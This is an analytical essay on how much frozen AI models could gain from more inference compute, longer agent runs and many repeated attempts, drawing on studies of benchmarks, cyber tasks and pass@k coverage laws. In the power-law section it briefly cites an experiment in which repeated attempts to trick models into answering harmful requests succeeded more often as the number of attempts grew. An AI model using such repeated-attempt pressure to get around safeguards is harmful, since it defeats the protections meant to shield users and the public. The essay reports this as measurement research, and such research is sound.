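# How far AI capability can grow from inference compute and parallel instances alone

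## The question and what it holds fixed

Inference compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses to work on a task. For years developers made language models more capable mainly by training bigger ones on more text. Since 2024 they have also let trained models do more work on each task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that several governments initiated, attributes part of the past year's progress to this "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer.

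To isolate this second source of progress, suppose all training stopped today and nobody found a better training method, while compute and energy became very cheap. People could run existing models for months on a single task, or millions of copies at once, but they could not make a better model. How much more capable would AI become?

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides a model's life into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer refines it, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. In deployment, people use it. Running the finished model is called inference, and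 ordinary inference does not change the weights. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change, so it can reuse what it worked out during deployment only if it receives that information again as text.

Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Token counts are a rough measure of inference compute, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier output. When a task involves more text than fits in the window, the model or the software around it has to drop or summarise some of the text, or store it elsewhere.

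An agent is a model running in a loop in which it uses a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next step. Each running copy of the model is an instance with its own context. Instances of one model share the same weights, but they can't access what the others have found unless a channel connects them. These channels are part of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and ways to reach other agents.

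The freeze also rules out a loop that developers may already use, in which a model works at length on many problems and its developer trains a new model on the best results. Ord calls this inference during training. He cites reports that OpenAI built o3 partly this way, and thinks repeated rounds could amount to a form of recursive self-improvement. In the thought experiment, results can be saved but not used for training.

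### How inference compute became a second axis

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the September announcement of the model o1, made inference compute a second way to scale models, beside training. Before answering, o1 works through the problem in a written chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. The gain from 12% to 74% reflects both training and inference, because o1 had also gone through large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Only the gain from 74% to 83% came from inference compute alone. OpenAI published a chart on which accuracy rises with both kinds of compute, though it needs careful reading, and the early reasoning models soon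 ran out of uses for extra tokens. OpenAI aimed for much longer reasoning from the start. *o1* (2024), a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown on the day of release: "we aim for future versions to think for hours, days, even weeks".

OpenAI says o1 learned through reinforcement learning to use extra thinking time to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and abandon failing approaches. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that a model can learn to use a larger team of agents in the same way. The thought experiment therefore starts from whatever skill at long and collective work the models had when training stopped, so the date of the freeze matters a good deal. Tillman believes that the leading companies began only within the past twelve months to train models that benefit from far more compute per task than they used in training,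 and perhaps only in some domains. A freeze in December 2026 would stop training while developers were still improving that skill.

### Why training could stop while models keep running

One reason forecasters ask about frozen models is that training data may run out. In October 2025, Ord cited reports that models substantially larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest practical gains, possibly because developers were running out of high-quality text. In one of Ord's scenarios, pretrained models stay near GPT-5's level while inference compute keeps growing. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a similar constraint at the end of the decade. The latest evidence does not yet show this constraint slowing progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an OpenAI graph that shows pretraining progress accelerating remarkably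 over the past year or so.

A shortage of chips could also limit larger training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time. The run would have used around half of them for three months, and the company needed those chips to serve its customers. Because training and inference compete for the same hardware, a developer short of chips may well choose to run its existing model rather than train a larger one.

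Law could force the same choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. These limits apply only to training, so they would protect much less than they appear to if a model below them could reach dangerous abilities by running for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) set out to test that concern in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

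Developers have also begun to pause or delay training by choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, though customers keep access to its current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This is only a weak version of the thought experiment, because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling in which Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible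 and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a plan that comes closer to a freeze. It would have companies disclose how they use their compute and move much of it away from capabilities research. In the paper's worked example, that research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Such a rule would slow progress in training while greatly increasing inference.

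### Three readings of "no algorithmic advances"

"Nobody finds a better method" can mean several things, and estimates of what frozen models could do depend heavily on which one the forecaster means.

On the strict reading, the model and its harness stay fixed and only the amount of compute changes. For example, in a team of agents that maintains a large piece of software, every instance would begin with today's instructions and tools, however many instances there are and however long they run.

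The middle reading lets the agents write notes and tools for their own use. An agent that finds a fault in the database can record it for later agents, and another can write a test that catches the fault if it recurs. The weights stay fixed, but by day 300 the team has notes and tools that it did not have on day one.

On the loose reading, human engineers may also improve the harness and how agents coordinate. For example, they might notice that forty agents keep repairing the same fault and build a better way of assigning work.

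The middle and loose readings are hard to separate. A harness is software, and agents write software, so a capable agent could redesign the harness it runs in. Whether the redesign counts as a tool for the agent's own use or as an algorithmic advance is largely a matter of definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a related problem in defining which uses of compute a slowdown should restrict. They counted doubtful cases as capabilities work and treated activities that need little computation as negligible. Both choices make sense for a rule that rations compute, but they fit the present question less well because redesigning a harness can take very little computation and still change what a model achieves.

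An older case shows how large that effect can be. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked at projections of how a model's pass rate would rise with training spending. The projected rate was only about 80% for a billion-dollar version and about 90% for a trillion-dollar version. The record pass rates were already higher than both because users had found more inventive ways to use existing models. A forecaster on the strict reading would have missed all of that gain.

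### Three ways to spend inference compute

One agent can work longer on a task, reasoning at greater length, checking more of its work and using its tools more. Many agents can instead try the same task independently, and then someone or something has to pick the best result. Or many agents can cooperate, dividing the task between them and sharing what they find. Real systems combine all of these. A team might split a project into parts, have five agents attempt each part and let each agent run for a day.

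While chips are scarce, these uses compete for them. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Amodei has estimated that the chips that trained a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it, and a hundredfold increase in compute per copy would cut each million to ten thousand. Inference costs also recur. A developer pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its customers. But *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* points out that a model that needs ten times the compute per answer needs it for every answer. Very cheap compute removes both obstacles, so the remaining question is what the extra work achieves.

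Ord expects extra inference compute to help most on tasks where someone can check a solution objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A person judging whether a sentence sounds friendly would gain little from another week of thought, and the same probably holds for a model.

### Speed, reliability and reach

"More capable" can mean at least three things here. A system may be faster, finishing the same tasks sooner. It may be more reliable, succeeding more often at tasks it already manages some of the time. Or it may do things it previously could not do in any number of attempts.

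The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such differences in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but is not necessarily faster at other tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, illustrates quality with the gap between humans and other animals.

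Greater speed and greater numbers have different effects. The guide uses the example of someone looking for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel at normal speed would find it only slightly sooner than one would. A group needs a task that can be divided, and communication between its members adds overhead. It can also combine varied knowledge and approaches, but this advantage shrinks when all the members are copies of one model.

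Bostrom also argued that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so that all three have the same "indirect reach". A fast mind, or a large team of minds, could do the research that leads to a better mind. The freeze closes most of that road, because a better model would need new weights. Frozen models have to gain reach directly, from longer runs and larger teams, and this is where forecasters disagree. Extra speed is easy to accept for work that divides well, and so is extra reliability where someone can check the answers. (The line between reliability and reach does blur at the edges. A model that succeeds once in ten thousand runs fails for every ordinary purpose, yet ten thousand independent runs would contain at least one success about 63% of the time.)

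Tillman is fairly optimistic about how far models can improve by using more compute per task than they did in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. For example, a model that practised with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task may keep improving at a million or a billion tokens, or it may stop improving at 100,000. Tillman's baseline is the level of per-task compute below which 99% of the training compute was spent, so that a few unusually long tasks don't distort the measure. If scores rise until a task uses 20 times that amount, the ceiling is 20. Tillman expects that in many cases there is no absolute ceiling, or one somewhere between a thousand and a million. These are expectations rather than measurements, and outsiders can hardly check them because developers do not publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

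Ruiloba Portilla reaches a more sceptical conclusion from published benchmark results. In every release period, the average score of the ten best models at each token budget flattens out as the budget grows, and models with more training compute score higher at any given budget. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed roughly fourteen times as many tokens to reach the same score as the larger models (1.6 million compared with 111,300). Ruiloba Portilla infers that a model's training compute sets an upper limit on what inference can add.

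That inference goes beyond what the data support. Each curve combines results from different models, so none shows how a single model performs at budgets far beyond its usual range. Many of the benchmarks are exams, where scores cannot exceed 100% and a month of work could improve little. On most of the benchmarks, the token budget at which scores peaked also grew from one period to the next. Tillman believes developers are learning to train models for longer work, which would explain this growth. If he is right, the ceiling for a frozen model depends on when it is frozen.

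## One agent working for longer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. The computation for one token is seldom enough to solve a hard problem, so a reasoning model writes down intermediate results and uses them as input for later steps. Writing more tokens lets it take more of these steps.

An agent can also test its ideas. Suppose it has to repair a fault in a large program. It reads the fault report, writes a plan, opens the files it suspects, changes some code and runs the tests. If they fail, the error message enters its context, and the agent can drop its first guess and try another. With a small budget, the run may end after one or two guesses, so a larger budget gives the agent more chances to find a repair that works. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes this as learning within the context, because the agent uses its observations and earlier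 attempts to choose better actions. A frozen model can learn in this sense, but only while the information stays in its context.

Long runs outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of the run and the harness replaces that part with the summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among the models they tested. Compaction lets a run continue for tens of millions of tokens, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

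Removing information from an agent's context can cost more than keeping it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the text that tools had returned to a coding agent. The cost rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it. The same paper notes that most of the tokens in such runs, and most of the cost, come from context that the agent rereads at each turn. A run of ten million tokens therefore contains much less than ten million tokens of new work.

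Doubling an agent's token limit can greatly increase its success rate. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested an agent on building working simulation models. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, the agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs, because it usually reached the limit before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it succeeded in 32 of 62. The energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight because far fewer runs failed.

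### Reading a capability curve

A capability curve, which plots a model's test score against the compute it is allowed to use, shows effects like this that a single score hides. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Most published curves use a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1 has such an axis, and accuracy climbs along a nearly straight line. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord warns that this makes progress look better than it is. A straight line on such a chart means that the score S depends on the compute C as

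S = a + b · log₁₀ C,

where b is the number of percentage points that the model gains from each tenfold increase. Turned round, the compute needed for a given score is

C = 10^((S − a)/b),

so the cost grows exponentially while the score grows by equal steps.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an example in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If each further gain of 25 percentage points also took 25 times as many tokens, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens to reach 55% and about 31 billion to reach 80%.

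Ord calls an exponential increase in cost the signature of brute force, which means trying a basic approach over and over. He compares o1's chart with an experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The curves from that experiment also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line can't show whether a model uses its extra tokens intelligently. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he finds little evidence for this in the data OpenAI released.

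A logarithmic axis can also make two models look closer in cost than they are. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed large gains over o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. But the most expensive o3 runs used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 runs. They cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI never showed the two models at the same cost, so the chart doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better model rather than more compute.

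Ord thinks real progress would mean a curve with a higher plateau or a steeper slope. His example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but the exponent halves, which doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart. The strict version of the thought experiment rules out both kinds of improvement, because freezing the model and its harness fixes the curve. Cheap compute only lets people move further along it.

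How much an agent gains from working longer depends partly on how success is measured. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. It also describes another common pattern, a power law, in which each doubling of the budget multiplies the score by a constant factor. METR generally draws agents' curves as flatter than people's. The agent does better with a small budget, but a person gains more from extra time and eventually overtakes it. METR thinks this pattern fits most tasks today, though that could change.

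### What larger budgets bought in tests

AISI's first study of large budgets, published in March 2026 with the AI security company Irregular, covered only cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Many earlier models had soon stopped improving as budgets grew because they lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes. Frontier models released since November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. Their success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, as in Ord's straight lines. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. An average run at the full budget cost around $10.

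McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether this held beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made five independent runs at every task under each of two conditions. After each submission, the model was told whether its answer was right in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if another model judged three in a row to be essentially the same. Adding earlier AISI data from two cyber benchmarks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

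The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, when the budget grew from the most that evaluators usually allow to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
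| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Answers to medical queries | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because the usual budgets there are already large, so most of the benefit comes before the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, starts from a smaller budget. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because the study used only twelve of its problems and the gain varied widely.

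On HealthBench, by contrast, increasing the budget 625-fold raised scores by 0.3 points, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. A model answering a medical query without tools has nothing to test its answer against. McFadyen and colleagues leave other explanations open: the models may lack the necessary knowledge, the automated grader may not give better answers higher scores, or the harness may be poorly suited to this kind of task.

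How the unsuccessful runs ended may matter more for the thought experiment than the average gains. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models learned whether each answer was right, 31.0% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath the figures were 30.3% and 5.0%. The models that repeated themselves had stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens, so cheaper tokens alone would not have helped them much, though some might have found a new approach if the harness had let them continue. Compute was more often the limit on TerminalBench, where 21.0% of runs ended in repetition and 13.2% at the token cap.

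Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. McFadyen and colleagues attributed most of the improvement between generations to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably; token savings were uneven. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

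AISI measured time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks, which are small, self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one recent model from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Models could thus complete tasks six or seven times as long with twenty times the tokens. The trend in horizons across models released in the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

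The 14-hour estimate is rough. According to AISI's earlier report on the same suite, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The estimate therefore probably extends a fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. AISI also warned in that report that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon at all. There is much better evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon than there is for its exact length.

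### Longer tasks need more tokens

One reason budgets matter so much is that longer tasks simply involve more work. AISI examined 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each one it found the smallest number of tokens with which any tested agent had succeeded, and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law. If h is the human time and T the number of tokens, it has the form

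T = c · h^α,

where c is a constant and AISI reports an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With 0.7 it needs about five times as many.

AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, so the trend can't come only from agents wasting tokens. Each task seems to require a minimum number of tokens. For instance, The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend, and AISI has checked it only in software and cybersecurity.

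AISI's examples also fit the formula poorly. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, the hour-long task would take 18 to 60 times as many tokens. The examples suggest something nearer a thousand times. AISI doesn't say whether it fitted tokens as a function of task length or the reverse, and switching the two would explain only part of the gap. The time horizons also suggest a steeper relationship. If twenty times the token budget allows tasks six or seven times as long, the exponent is about 1.5 to 1.7. But a horizon requires 80% success, while the formula is fitted to the single success that used the fewest tokens, so the two need not agree.

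The difference matters for long projects. If a model needs a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, then it needs between 13 and 40 million for a 40-hour week of work under the fitted law, and at least a billion going by AISI's examples. One measured case is near the higher estimate. AISI notes that on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

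Longer tasks use more tokens, which also weakens Ord's pessimistic reading of straight lines. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. An agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute for the same amount of human work. Compute is becoming less productive only in the second case.

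A chart can show the exponentially rising cost that Ord describes even when an agent is just as productive on long tasks as on short ones. Suppose ten tasks take a human 1, 2, 4 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes, and an agent always needs 20,000 tokens per minute of human work. Each doubling of the token budget lets the agent finish exactly one more task, so its score forms a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis. AISI thinks something similar helps explain why its curves rise so smoothly, since each larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach.

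Whether real agents stay that productive depends on the exponent. At 1 or below, a longer task costs no more per hour of human work than a short one. With cheap compute, the length of task an agent could complete would then grow in proportion to the budget, as long as the model could keep working well. At 1.5 or more, each additional hour costs more than the last.

### Working past the limits of training

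A sufficient budget helps only if the model can use it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Let N be his baseline, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used less than N. Suppose a model trained almost entirely on tasks using 10¹⁷ operations each, plus a single task that used 10²¹. The model would have learned very little from that one task, so useful work far above 10¹⁷ operations would still count as extrapolation.

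Besides the ceiling, Tillman describes extrapolation by its slope, which compares progress beyond N with progress before it. Let f be the curve fitted to the model's performance below N, extended to larger amounts of compute. At any compute C above N, the slope p is the number that makes

performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose a model scores 60% at N and has been gaining 10 percentage points from each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend gives 70% at ten times N. If the model actually scores 65%, p is 0.5, because the extra compute produced half the expected gain. If it stays at 60%, p is zero and the model gains nothing from the extra compute.

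Tillman expects the gains from longer work to have a high ceiling where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. He says there is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the first reasoning models, lacked this ability: extra tokens improved their answers only up to the length of the longest reasoning they had practised.

Other findings are consistent with this. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested smaller models derived from R1 on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled size. As the problems grew, the models wrote longer answers, but their chance of success fell roughly exponentially. Larger models solved larger problems, though with diminishing returns. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*,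 joelbkr writes that even the most capable models of April 2025 stopped improving after a few hours of work. AISI dates the change in cybersecurity to November 2025, which matches Tillman's view that developers began to master extrapolation only in the past year.

This agreement in timing is suggestive, but none of these studies measures extrapolation directly, because outsiders don't know N for any of the models. A developer could produce the same curves by training on much longer tasks, in which case the newer models would only be using budgets they were trained with. Better compaction could also explain some of the change. AISI compared old and new models in the same type of harness and concluded that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, but it could not measure precisely how much the harness contributed. It also cited METR results suggesting that some software tasks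 may not show the same steady gains.

Which explanation is right makes little difference for a frozen model, because under both, the useful length of its work depends on training that has already happened. Even the reasoning settings that users choose come from training. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how models learn to reason with low, medium or high effort, and notes that each size of GPT-5.6 has five or six such settings. A user can select a longer setting, but cannot teach the model to work well for longer than it already can.

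Training only partly determines the limit. Tillman expects better context management to raise it, and under the looser readings of the freeze, engineers or the agents themselves could still improve how a harness stores and summarises a long run. Extra inference can also replace some training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to reach the same score. At that rate, a frozen model would need about 630 times as much inference compute to match a successor with 100 times its training compute. This substitution works only while more inference still raises the frozen model's score.

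### When longer work makes the answer worse

More tokens can also make results worse. A model may abandon a correct answer after further reasoning, or fill its context with mistakes and then build on them. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer runs lowered performance. They also capped their own model calls at 16,000 reasoning tokens each, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that length.

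*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that the accuracy of coding agents peaks at intermediate cost and that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the average failed task cost 3.7 times as much as the average solved one. The extra work may not have caused the failures, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often, and an agent that can't find a solution tends to keep going until something stops it. To find out whether working longer causes failures, researchers have to vary the budget on the same tasks.

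Most of the curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study cannot show such harm, even though the budget varies, because they are based on each run's best answer so far. A model that finds the right answer at 1 million tokens and abandons it at 2 million still counts as successful, so these curves can never fall as the budget grows.

For the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also scored the first or the last answer instead of the best one. This lowered the results on most benchmarks, most strongly on HealthBench, where models had no way to test their answers to medical queries and replaced good answers with worse ones. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. The newest model in the comparison came out in March 2026, so the problem of replacing good answers had persisted into that year's models.

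A model can still benefit from more compute after a longer chain of thought stops helping. On Humanity's Last Exam, where performance peaked at 16,000 tokens, the same models gained about 12 points when each call was capped at that length and the total budget grew to 5 million tokens, largely by submitting many short answers. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 without it. Fully independent attempts are a separate matter, though for some of the newest models, one long run on FrontierMath beat ten shorter runs with the same total budget.

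Some overlong work only wastes compute. In the power electronics study, 4 of 24 runs hit the token limit after the agent had already saved a simulation model that passed. When the harness showed the agent its remaining budget, this no longer happened, and energy use per solved task fell by about 40%. Such waste wouldn't matter if compute were very cheap. Losing a correct answer is more serious. A harness can save every answer the model gives, but something then has to pick the best one. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues used another language model to choose, which recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

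## Many independent attempts and the problem of choosing among them

When many instances try the same task independently, extra compute makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, but it helps much less with identifying that answer.

### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the model solves the problem at least once with probability

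1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and p is 1%, then 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 attempts give 99%. A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. The model's coverage, also written pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, over up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved 82.9% of 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH at least once in 100 attempts. In 10,000 attempts it solved 98.44%, all but two. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs in real software, another open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the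 time solved 43%. Five attempts by this model solved more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same harness, at less than a third of the cost.

Some of this coverage may come from luck. If the answer to a question is a whole number below 20, a model that guesses at random will find it within a few dozen attempts, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating such correct answers as evidence of reasoning ability. Guessing probably helps explain how Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Guessing explains less of the larger models' coverage. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to easier word problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

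The meaning of "one attempt" also varies. On the software problems, an attempt was a whole run in which the model read files and edited code. Rute (2026), writing on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, complains that some developers count every call to a model as an attempt while others count a run of thousands of calls as one, so their pass@k figures are hard to compare.

### Where the power law comes from

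Brown and colleagues found that average coverage c often follows a simple law,

−log c ≈ a · k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, −log c nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. The law then means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor. On MATH, the share fell from 17.1% to 1.56% over two tenfold steps, or by a factor of a little more than three per step.

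The formula for a single problem predicts much faster progress. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, every ten further attempts cut the chance that all of them fail by about two thirds, so that chance falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual problems behave this way and showed that the slower law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty.

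Let D(p) describe how the problems are spread over values of p. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · D(p) dp.

When k is large, the model has already solved nearly every problem whose p is well above 1/k, so only the spread near zero matters. There, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If D(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) near zero, the integral becomes

U(k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

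where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. In the simplest case, the problems are spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 1, b is 1, and U(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts then leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If more of the problems are very hard, b is smaller. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law in coverage implies such a pile-up of very hard problems. An experiment in which researchers repeatedly tried to trick models into answering harmful requests supports this. The success rate followed a power law for most models, but it rose faster for Llama 3 8B, which had no such pile-up and answered every request within the number of attempts allowed.

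An average success rate can therefore be a very poor guide to how much more attempts will help. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on MATH problems. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard, but they give only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Problems that no number of attempts will solve

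If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is zero, then the chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, is 1 for every k, and the problem stays unsolved. If a fifth of the problems are like this, coverage levels off at 80%. Brown and colleagues found an extreme case in the Pythia models, which had seen little code in training and solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. But if p is 10⁻³⁰, enough attempts would be unaffordable at any plausible future price of compute.

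Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tested whether there is a limit to what GPT-5 can solve through repeated attempts. FrontierMath is suited to this test because its answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions that a model can't guess. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points, but the last added only 1.5, so Epoch AI guessed that the share solved at least once would never pass 50%. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

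This doesn't prove that p was zero, because 100 failures in a row on any one problem rule out only success rates above about 3%. Epoch AI gives the example of a proof with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts, and 709 attempts would give it an even chance of at least one success.

The answer key may also have caused some of the failures. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure however often the model gives it. Brown and colleagues had earlier found that the only grade-school problem Llama-3-70B-Instruct missed in all 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key.

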